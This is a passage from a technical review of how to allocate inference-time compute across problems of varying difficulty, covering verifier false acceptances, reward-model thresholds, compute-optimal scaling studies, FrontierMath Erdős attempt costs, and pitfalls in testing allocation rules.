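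Bae derives from this a threshold beyond which the order of the problems no longer matters. The verifier accepts something after 1/a attempts on average, so once the average budget per problem, u, reaches the mean of 1/a across the workload, there are roughly enough attempts for every problem to leave the pool. If every problem were impossible, a would equal α, and the pool would empty at u = 1/α, or u × α = 1. Solvable problems leave sooner, which lowers the threshold. The threshold value of u × α is 0.88 for Pythia-1.4B on MATH, where 64% of the problems were never solved, and 0.29 for Llama-3-8B, where 15% were never solved.

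Much of the gain is lost well before the threshold. For Pythia-1.4B, half of the largest possible gain is lost when u × α reaches about 0.25. Keeping at least half therefore requires α below about 6% with an average of four attempts per problem, and below 0.4% with an average of 64. Showing with 95% confidence that α is below 0.4% takes about 750 independent wrong attempts with no false acceptances.

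### Using a reward model's score as a pass mark

A learned model can act as a verifier if the system accepts every attempt that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but rejects more correct answers. Bae tested this with stored scores for Llama-3.1-8B's attempts at hard problems.

Most of the reward models barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, nine reward models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. On MATH500, a Qwen PRM reached 0.76, but the next best reached only 0.60.

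Even with the Qwen PRM as verifier, round-robin solved far fewer problems than with a perfect verifier. With two attempts per problem on 173 hard MATH500 problems, it solved 25.6% with a perfect verifier. It solved 12.6% when the PRM's threshold accepted 5% of wrong answers, and 3.5% when the threshold accepted 1%, because the PRM then rejected 85% of correct answers. Informed allocation gained between 1.1 and 1.7 points with the PRM, compared with 2.5 with a perfect verifier. With 16 attempts per problem and the 5% threshold, round-robin returned correct answers to 46% of the problems and wrong answers to 38%, while it would have solved 98% with a perfect verifier.

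The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar tested a learned verifier on SWE-bench Verified and found that, with one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. Filtering became useful with two attempts, and a stricter threshold became useful with four.

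Bae suggests requiring several acceptances for problems that look hopeless from past results, but has not tested this. The benefit of doing so would depend on how often a verifier that accepts one wrong answer also accepts the next.

### Choosing the number of attempts from the score distribution

Some systems have no pass mark and return the highest-scoring attempt. For these systems, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose OptScale in *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*. OptScale predicts how many attempts are needed to get a high enough score.

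OptScale assumes that the scores for a question follow a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, with parameters μ for its centre and σ for its spread. If F(s) is the chance that one attempt scores below s, the highest of N scores is below s with probability F(s)^N. To reach s with probability C, the system needs

N = ⌈log(1 − C) / log F(s)⌉.

This is the target-probability rule with the chance of a high enough score in place of the chance of a correct answer. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.2 and a required score of 0.9, about 4.5% of attempts score high enough, so a 95% chance of getting at least one requires 65 attempts. If σ is 0.15, it requires 157. The number of attempts therefore depends heavily on the upper tail of the distribution, where there are few scores to fit.

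One version of OptScale estimates μ and σ only from the scores seen so far. The other starts with a small trained network's prediction of μ and σ, then updates that prediction. Both first make about a third of the maximum number of attempts, then continue until they reach the calculated N or the maximum. The table compares the trained version with making all 64 attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | All 64 attempts | OptScale | Tokens saved |
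|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 94.0% | 94.6% | 56% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 46% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 68.8% | 68.6% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% | <0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60% |

OptScale kept accuracy almost unchanged, but 64 attempts can be a weak baseline. On MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B scored 94.8% with a fixed eight attempts, using less than a third of the tokens OptScale used in the first row. With at most eight attempts, the version of OptScale without training matched that accuracy with about half the tokens.

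In the last row, Llama-3.1-8B's final answers were all wrong, yet OptScale stopped early on many questions. It does so only when its formula predicts that high scores are likely, so the PRM was probably giving high scores to wrong answers.

An answer with a high score is more likely to be correct, but how likely depends on the problem's success probability p. Suppose 30% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones score above 0.9. Then 86% of the attempts scoring above 0.9 are correct when p = 0.5, but only 24% are when p = 0.05. OptScale would make 47 attempts at the harder problem to have a 95% chance of at least one score above 0.9, and an answer with such a score would still probably be wrong.

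Making more attempts raises the highest score, so accuracy depends on how reliable the top scores are. Iyengar compared two ways of selecting from answers generated by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of reward models and judges gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same combined score gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judgment.

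Without a verifier or reward model, a system can use the generating model's uncertainty. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) pick the attempt where the model was least uncertain about its words near the end. This method was about as accurate as majority voting across seven benchmarks, and it also works for answers that can't be counted as votes. Uncertainty also tended to be higher on harder problems. But a model can be confident and wrong, and Giannone and colleagues consider further sampling wasteful on problems where the model makes the same early mistake nearly every time.

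## What compute-optimal scaling studies imply for hard problems

When p is close to zero, an allocator that only sets the number of attempts can either make a great many or, like the marginal-value rule on a small budget, make none. Studies of compute-optimal inference add the option of changing the method. They fix the budget for each problem and look for the method that uses it best, such as independent attempts, step-by-step search or repeated revision of one answer.

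### Matching the method to the difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, defined the goal that later studies adopted. For a question q and a budget of N generated solutions, the compute-optimal strategy is the method and settings θ with the highest chance of a correct final answer:

θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of P(final answer correct | q, θ, N).

The chance of success on a new question is unknown, so the researchers used difficulty as a guide. They sorted questions into five bins by difficulty, found the best method for each bin on half of the questions, and tested those choices on the other half.

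The researchers had PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, attempt each of 500 MATH test problems 2,048 times, then divided the problems into five equal groups by success rate. These groups predicted the benefit of extra computation better than MATH's official difficulty levels did. A second version grouped the problems by a process reward model's average score for the same attempts, so it needed no answer key.

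One set of experiments compared best-of-N with beam search, both guided by a PRM, at budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest group, no method made much progress. Beam search probably declined on easy problems because it found solutions that the PRM scored too highly, some with pointless repeated steps and others only one or two steps long.

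The other experiments used a version of the model trained to revise its own answers. Its success rate rose gradually with each revision, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore chose from all the answers in a chain instead of returning the last. With a budget of 128 answers, a single long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while several shorter chains worked best on harder ones. For an allocator, each whole chain counts as one attempt with its own success probability p.

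Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. In the search experiments, 16 solutions did about as well as 64 from best-of-N, and in the revision experiments, 64 did better than 256. Grouping problems by PRM score worked almost as well as grouping them by measured success, although some of the gain in the search experiments disappeared at larger budgets.

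These savings leave out the 2,048 attempts per question used to measure difficulty, which Snell and colleagues say they ignored for simplicity. That is more than 40 times the 48 solutions saved by going from 64 to 16. With a perfect verifier, 2,048 attempts would have at least a 95% chance of solving any question with p above about 0.15%, so few questions would be left to allocate attempts to. The fourfold gain is therefore what an allocator could achieve if it already knew the difficulty. A practical allocator has to use one of the estimates described earlier that take less compute, and count the compute it uses as part of the budget.

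### The hardest fifth and the larger model

The model may have produced some correct answers in the hardest group even though its results there didn't improve. If a question has p = 0.005, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts is 72%, but the PRM then has to pick out one or two correct answers from more than 250 wrong ones. The system had no perfect verifier, so its results reflect both the difficulty of producing a correct answer and the difficulty of recognising it. With unit tests or a proof checker, more attempts might have helped on some of these questions.

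Snell and colleagues also asked whether the computation would be better spent on a larger model. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, takes about M times as much computation both to train and to run. If the small model may use the same total, the computation it has for each answer grows by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in the training data. The comparison model was about 14 times larger. The small model could therefore use about 258 times its normal computation per answer at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79 and 16 times at R = 22. Extra computation for the small model generally won on easy and medium questions and when R was small. The larger model generally won on the hardest questions and when R was large.

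An allocator usually chooses between models that already exist, so the compute used to train them no longer matters. Counting only inference compute, the small model gets about 14 attempts for each attempt by the larger one, slightly fewer than in the least favourable of these comparisons. The larger model also had only one attempt per question in the experiment, and more attempts might improve its results on hard questions. Both points favour passing hard problems to a larger model sooner than the original comparison suggests.

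The ratio of two models' sizes may also differ from the ratio of their prices or running times. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites work in which the time spent reading data from memory removed much of the apparent advantage of small models making many attempts. Comparing the price or running time per solved problem avoids this error.

### Results with other models and reward models

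Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* with seven PRMs and Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced the five equal groups with fixed ranges of p because equal groups are not very informative for a strong model. Qwen2.5-72B solved 76.2% of the MATH500 problems more than 80% of the time, so at least three of its five groups would contain only such problems.

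The best method depended on model size and problem difficulty. DVTS, one of the methods in the table, splits beam search into several separate searches so that the whole budget doesn't go to continuing one highly scored early step.

| Model size | Easy (p above 50%) | Medium (10–50%) | Hard (below 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
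| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Step-by-step search helped smaller models most on harder problems, which agrees with the results for PaLM. Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest models reason well enough without help at each step. Another possible reason is that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had few hard MATH500 problems left, which makes its result in the last column less certain.

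Changing the PRM could reverse the ranking of methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, searches guided by Math-Shepherd or either of two RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting, while searches guided by Skywork or Qwen PRMs improved markedly as the budget grew. A PRM trained on another model's solutions may score a step incorrectly, causing beam search to discard good partial solutions. Best-of-N uses the PRM only at the end, so a poor PRM affects the result less.

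The choice of PRM also affected how much compute the search used. At the same nominal budget, searches with one RLHFlow PRM generated almost twice as many tokens as searches with the other. The headline results, in which small models beat much larger ones, also rely on large PRMs. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on MATH500 with a 72-billion-parameter PRM and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the higher score required running a model about ten times the generator's size on every candidate.

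The gains were smaller on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, coverage rose a lot as the budget grew, but the accuracy of the chosen answers improved only moderately. Switching to a different model of the same size helped far more.

| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best method with 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, one attempt | 92.4% | 63.3% |

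R1-Qwen-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the long reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. With search, the ordinary model almost matched R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500 but still trailed it by eight problems out of 30 on the AIME. A single attempt by R1-Qwen-7B is much longer than the ordinary model's, but the ordinary model's results relied on a whole search and a large PRM.

### Longer attempts or more attempts

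Reasoning models like R1-Qwen-7B write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The allocation method can therefore also set the length of each attempt, because the same number of tokens can cover a few long attempts or many short ones.

Long attempts have a clear advantage when each step needs the result of the one before. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that on some problems about whether points in a graph are connected, matching one long chain of reasoning can take exponentially many short ones. Suppose a task requires 20 choices between two options. A short attempt that has to guess them all succeeds with probability p = 1/2^20, or about one in a million. A longer attempt that works out each choice in turn may succeed most of the time.

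*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar advantage on tasks that require carrying out many steps in order. Gemma3 models either reasoned at length or took a majority vote over several short answers, using the same total number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, while reasoning helped a great deal. This test doesn't show how short attempts would do with a verifier.

Other studies favour several attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent solutions did better than chains in which each solution builds on earlier ones. One explanation it considers is that a model explores fewer new ideas when it can see its earlier answers. *ParaThinker* (2025) concludes that lengthening a single chain is less effective than exploring several. To look for the cause, the study made a model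 continue from the first part, up to 1,600 tokens, of reasoning that had led to a wrong answer.

The two groups of results can both be right, because a long attempt helps when the problem needs many dependent steps and a fresh attempt helps when the model has started in the wrong direction. The distinction is also blurred, since a long chain may already include several tries. *Parason* (2026) found that in hard cases, most of the steps in long reasoning that could have run in parallel were separate trials of the same problem.

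No single reasoning length is best in general. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) varied the number and length of reasoning chains and found that accuracy differed substantially between combinations with the same total budget. Using more chains or longer ones sometimes lowered accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with questions that require factual knowledge. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* cites a comparison of agents, which use tools to work through a task. Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark in that comparison.

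A model's assessment of its own answer can also determine whether to continue. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B to follow each answer with a correctness verdict and a confidence level. The system stops when the verdict is positive and the confidence is high enough, and otherwise prompts the model to revise its answer. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it used three rounds per question and matched a ten-answer majority vote with about half the tokens. The system stops too early if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, as happens with other overconfident predictors.

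Attempts at hard problems tend to use more compute, even with the same settings. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that both reasoning and non-reasoning models generate more tokens on problems they solve less often. An allocator that counts attempts therefore underestimates the share of compute that hard problems use.

### Comparing methods by cost and success probability

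With a perfect verifier, these choices reduce to a simple comparison. Suppose an attempt by some method costs c and succeeds with probability p. A budget of B pays for B/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(B/c) = e^(−B·r/c), with r = −ln(1 − p) as before.

The best method for a problem is the one with the largest r/c, and apart from rounding, this doesn't depend on the budget. When p is small, the best method is the one with the lowest c/p, as in the earlier comparison with a stronger model. A method with four times the c is then worth using only if its p is more than four times as high.

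The answer can differ from problem to problem. In this invented example, a long attempt uses as much compute as four short ones, and the budget allows 16 short attempts.

| Problem | Method | p | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Short attempts | 0.01 | 16 | 15% |
| Hard | Long attempts | 0.06 | 4 | 22% |
| Easier | Short attempts | 0.3 | 16 | 99.7% |
| Easier | Long attempts | 0.6 | 4 | 97% |

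An allocator that kept the estimate of 0.01 after switching to long attempts would calculate a 4% chance of solving the hard problem, when the real chance is 22%. It might then skip a problem worth trying. The allocator therefore needs a new estimate of p whenever the model, method or length limit changes. After a change of model or method, it can convert the old estimates into rough new ones using a calibration set, as Bae did for related models, but this requires results for both the old and new versions on some of the same problems.

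The comparison also needs a verifier. When a PRM picks the answer, a new method changes both p and the kinds of mistakes the PRM has to detect, as in the Llama searches that did worse than a majority vote. In such cases, the only safe way to compare methods is to measure final accuracy on held-out problems.

Repeated attempts by the same model can eventually stop solving new problems. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that, with parallel methods, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved. The research organisation Epoch AI reported on GPT-5's performance on a set of difficult mathematics problems in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). After 32 runs, it judged that 100 more attempts would not solve many more of the problems.

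### Open problems on a fixed budget

In a newer Epoch AI benchmark, p is very low for almost every problem. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so false acceptances should be extremely rare. In the official test, each of five models made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

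Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and several versions of the agent software. The table combines these attempts with the official run and leaves out seven unsolved problems that had fewer than two complete attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
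| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The 14 successful ones account for only about $4,600 of this, so stopping at the first success would have saved very little.

Epoch AI estimates that the official run cost roughly $20,000, or 68 budgets of $300. The actual cost was probably nearer $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software calculated GPT-6 Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which were about half the correct ones, so each failed attempt actually cost $545 to $572. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the correct prices, which removed problem 1, solved in the official run for $405.

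The later attempts therefore solved only two more problems, 548 and 571. If the $220,000 includes the official run, each of those two solutions cost about $90,000, compared with about $10,000 per solution for a run that stops at $300. Whether this was worthwhile depends on the value of a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom consider $10,000 modest for an important open problem.

Longer attempts may have mattered more than additional ones. Every recorded solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so repeated attempts capped at $300 each might never have solved them. The evidence is only four solutions, and the model could see its remaining budget and may have adjusted its spending to fit. The researchers say that a systematic study of attempt length and number of attempts has yet to be done.

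Fresh attempts produced different ideas on some problems. On a first inspection, the six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four solutions to problem 126 also used three. The two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same.

The 172 failures are weak evidence about any one problem because they are spread over 56 problems, about three each. A problem with a success probability of p = 0.05 fails three times in a row 86% of the time. Pooling the failures to get a low upper limit on p would also be a mistake, because these 56 problems were grouped together because every attempt on them failed.

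The estimates also apply only to formal proofs. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its informal proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A system that accepted informal proofs could have a much higher success probability p on the same problems, though its verifier would make more mistakes.

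By October 29, 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. GPT-6 Astra had already failed two or more times on at least five of the 12 solved problems beyond its original five. We can't estimate p from announced solutions alone, because they don't include the number of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator". But they show that an allocator should keep the problems it gives up on and estimate p again when a new model or method becomes available.

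## Testing whether an allocation rule is worth using

The same allocation rule can achieve most of the possible gain on one workload and none on another, so anyone planning to use one should test it on their own kind of problem. The test requires a record of past attempts, each marked right or wrong. Most of the testing can then be done without calling the model again.

### Measuring the headroom

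The headroom is the gain available to an allocator that knows every p. One can measure it by using each problem's recorded success rate as its p, allocating the planned budget with the marginal-value rule, and comparing the expected coverage with that of uniform allocation. If the difference is small, there is no reason to build a predictor.

In Bae's replays, the headroom at an average of 16 attempts per problem ranged from 0.2 to 8.4 points. The lowest figure came from GPT-4o-mini on grade-school word problems, where 93% of single attempts succeeded. The target-probability rule captured 102% of the headroom there, but it differed from the oracle by less than 0.01 points. Headroom can also be small when a model solves almost nothing, as with Gemma-2B on programming contests, where it was 1.8 points.

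A short record makes this estimate unreliable. A problem that failed all 64 recorded attempts could still have p as high as 4.6%, but the calculation treats it as impossible and counts no loss for skipping it, which overstates the headroom.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is round-robin if a verifier checks the attempts during sampling, and uniform allocation if nothing does.

Suppose half of a large set of problems have p = 0.5, the other half have p = 0.01, and the budget averages eight attempts per problem. Uniform allocation solves 53.7% of them. Under round-robin, the easy problems use an average of two attempts each, which leaves 14 for each hard one. This raises the share solved to 57%. An allocator that knew every p could do no better, because the remaining problems are all equally hard. A new rule could therefore beat uniform allocation by three percentage points here even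 if its predictions contributed nothing.

With a verifier, the headroom should also be measured from round-robin. The oracle then works through the problems from highest p to lowest, staying with each until it is solved. At 16 attempts per problem, Bae estimated this headroom at 17.1 points for Pythia-1.4B on MATH and 15.6 for Gemma-2B. Thompson Sampling with a history prior gained 11.1 points for Pythia and 3.4 for Gemma in the matching replays, so a large headroom doesn't mean that a rule can capture it with the available information.

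A crude rule makes a useful second baseline. Bae's study tested route-finding programs that had learned on evenly scattered points and did much worse on clustered ones. Giving clustered maps 20 times as many attempts captured just over half of the headroom for the two programs that clustering affected most. For language models, the equivalent rule would allocate attempts by a benchmark's official difficulty levels.

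An allocation rule should also be compared with other uses of the computation. For one of the route-finding programs, reallocation reduced the average excess over a near-optimal route from 28.2% to 24.3%. A simple local search, which takes about three milliseconds per route, reduced it to 2.5%, and reallocation no longer helped once the local search had been applied.

### Counting everything the rule uses

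Both sides of a comparison must have the same total budget, which they did not in the test by Zhai and colleagues.

Pilot attempts count towards the budget, although their answers can stay in the pool of candidates. Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, shows how much this matters for route-finding programs. On a half-clustered set of maps, reallocation reduced the excess length of one program's routes by 11.5% when the allocator used 500 stored routes per map to decide how to divide a budget of 100 per map. The reduction was only 3.4% when the allocator had to learn from 20 pilot routes that counted towards the budget.

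Better use of the same number of pilots can recover much of the loss. In Bae's later study, fitting a curve to 20 pilot routes per map and refitting it partway through captured about 90% of the headroom for the two programs that clustering affected most, but did 1.35% worse than uniform allocation for the third. With language models, the allocator was 1.7 to 4.2 points below round-robin when it used the smaller-model pilots that Bae tried.

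The attempts used to train a predictor also count. Training the mathematics predictor of Damani and colleagues took 1.9 million attempts. At 16 attempts per question, the predictor saves four to eight attempts on each question, so it takes 240,000 to 480,000 questions to save as many attempts as training used.

Two allocations with the same number of attempts can also use different numbers of tokens, because attempts at hard problems tend to be longer. Suppose an attempt takes 300 tokens on an easy problem and 600 on a hard one. Ten attempts at each use 9,000 tokens. Moving six attempts from the easy problem to the hard one raises the total by 20%, to 10,800.

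### How reused attempts make luck look like skill

A test can give a badly wrong result if it uses the same attempts to set the allocation and to score it. Suppose 100 problems all have p = 0.5, so no allocation can beat a uniform one, and two attempts at each have been recorded. By chance, about 25 problems have two successes, 50 have one and 25 have none. An allocator dividing 200 attempts among the problems then treats these observed success rates as the true p.

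| Recorded successes | Problems | Estimated p | Attempts each | Solved, scored on the record | Solved, with new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 of 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 3 or 4 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| 0 of 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All, adaptive | 100 | – | 2 on average | 70.3 | 57.8 |
| All, uniform | 100 | – | 2 | 62.5 | 75 |

The adaptive allocation scores 7.8 points higher than uniform allocation when evaluated on the recorded attempts, but 17.2 points lower when evaluated on new ones. The allocator skipped problems whose recorded attempts had all failed by chance. The evaluation on those same attempts counted these problems as impossible, so skipping them did not lower the score.

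Measuring difficulty on one set of attempts and scoring the allocation on another prevents this. In the later route-finding study, Bae stored 1,000 routes per map and used the first 200 to measure difficulty and the other 800 for scoring.

But splitting the record can also mislead, as Bae's earlier study shows. Bae first estimated the headroom for three route-finding programs on maps like those they had trained on, using the same stored routes to choose and score the allocation. The estimated reduction in excess route length was more than 2% for all three. When Bae used half of the routes to choose the allocation and the other half to score it, the gain almost vanished, and Bae concluded that it had never existed. A correction in November 2026 withdrew that conclusion. The table gives the three sets of estimates as percentage reductions in excess route length.

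| Program | Same routes for both | Separate halves | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 2.23% | 0.49% | 1.57% |
| Attention Model | 2.57% | 0.17% | 1.12% |
| Sym-NCO | 2.21% | 0.22% | 1.19% |

The first estimates were too high because Bae had averaged only 200 random orderings of the stored routes, and the allocator fitted its choices to the random errors in those averages. The second estimates were too low because half of the routes describe each map less accurately than the full set does. The exact calculation averages over every possible ordering, as the pass@k formula does for right-or-wrong attempts. The gain on clustered maps remained after the correction.

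The exact calculation gives the true value here because each program had a fixed pool of 800 routes. When the stored attempts are only a random sample, some bias remains. In Bae's simulations with no true headroom, the estimated gain still averaged 0.15% to 0.52%, and Bae treats anything below about 1% as indistinguishable from zero.

The exact calculation on the full record is therefore the better way to estimate headroom if the record is long. A real rule still needs separate attempts for scoring, because the results won't be available in advance when the rule is used. Bae's earlier study also suggests checking the whole procedure by resampling one problem's record many times to build an artificial workload, then running the full analysis on it. All the problems in this workload are equally hard, so any gain the analysis shows is an error.

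### Small or unrepresentative test sets

If each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 has a 50% chance of being solved, the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points for the score from a single run and 9.1 for the difference between two independent runs.

Measured variation is similar in size. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) evaluated one model 16 times on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with eight attempts per problem each time. Coverage averaged 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-attempt accuracy across random seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a full range rather than a standard deviation, since 30 independent problems can't give a standard deviation above about 9 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) says a three-point gain from a single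 run on such a benchmark is usually noise.

More attempts per problem reduce this noise. According to *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), the variance of average accuracy is roughly

p(1 − p)/(Qk),

for Q problems with k attempts each, where p is the average success rate. The paper recommends at least 64 attempts per problem. Extra attempts don't make 60 problems more representative, however. To allow for that, a tester can calculate the difference between two rules on each problem, then resample the problems many times to see how much the average difference varies.

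The difficulty of the test set also matters. Testing only on easy problems would not have shown the target-probability rule's poor results on hard workloads, and Bae recommends always reporting results on them.

Settings chosen on one range of difficulty may not suit another. Park and colleagues point out that tuning a fixed number of attempts on the easiest level of MATH500 would yield a small number, which could be far too few for harder problems. Their adaptive rule used about four times as many attempts on the hardest level as on the easiest. A predictor tuned on one source of problems therefore needs testing on a harder source, with results reported for each difficulty level.

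An allocator that fixes the number of attempts per group in advance can also go over budget when the mix of problems changes. Suppose easy, medium and hard problems get 2, 10 and 20 attempts. If they make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the workload, the average is eight attempts per problem. If the easy and hard shares swap, the average rises to 13.4, which is 68% over budget. An allocator can avoid this by tracking its average use and recalculating the attempts for each group when the mix changes.

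### Average difficulty and spread

The right summary of difficulty for judging a workload depends on how attempts are scored. In Bae's route-finding study, which scored attempts by route length, the gain depended on the spread of difficulty, not its average. For a given spread, harder workloads gained more if the maps were hard because of clustering, and less if they were hard because they had more points.

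The simplest case of Bae's model shows why the spread in difficulty matters. In this case, the expected excess length after k attempts is b/k, where b measures a map's difficulty, and the best k is proportional to √b. For two maps with b = 1 and b = 16, giving each map 10 attempts leaves a total excess of 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7. Giving the easier map 4 attempts and the harder one 16 leaves 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is 26% less. That percentage stays the same if both maps are ten times harder or the budget is doubled. If both maps have the same b, an equal split is already best.

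When each attempt is scored as either right or wrong, reallocation can achieve little on a modest budget if every problem's success probability is close to zero, however much the problems differ. On four mathematics workloads scored this way, Bae found that the headroom was strongly related to average difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 when spread was held fixed. The correlation between headroom and spread was negative on three of the four workloads.

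Bae also rescored one set of MATH attempts with two reward models instead of an answer key. With these scores, more spread was associated with more headroom, but for one of the reward models, average difficulty was still the stronger predictor. Calculating headroom directly is safer than inferring it from spread or average difficulty.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
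|---|---|---|
| Almost every problem gets one attempt | Predicted p is far too high, as with raw PRM scores | Compare average predictions with measured success rates |
| Almost every problem gets the maximum | Most problems are too hard to reach the target within the cap, or the lower-quantile estimates are zero because of too few training attempts | Find the share of problems whose measured p is too low for the cap, and measure more attempts on some of the others |
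| Gains at small budgets turn into losses at large ones | Impossible problems have small positive predictions and absorb the extra attempts | Count the attempts spent on never-solved problems, and try setting attempts by group |
| Many accepted answers are wrong | The verifier passes too many incorrect attempts for problems with such a low p | Measure the false acceptance rate on hard problems |
| The gain disappears with new attempts | The same attempts set and scored the allocation | Score the rule on separate attempts |
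| The rule beats uniform allocation but not round-robin | The gain comes from stopping at the first success | Give the rule the same prediction for every problem and see whether the gain changes |
| The number of attempts is on budget but the computing bill is too high | The rule moves attempts to problems with longer outputs, or pilots and predictors are missing from the count | Compare total tokens, including pilots and predictors |
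| The average number of attempts rises after launch | The mix of problems has become harder | Compare the current share of problems in each group with the planned share |
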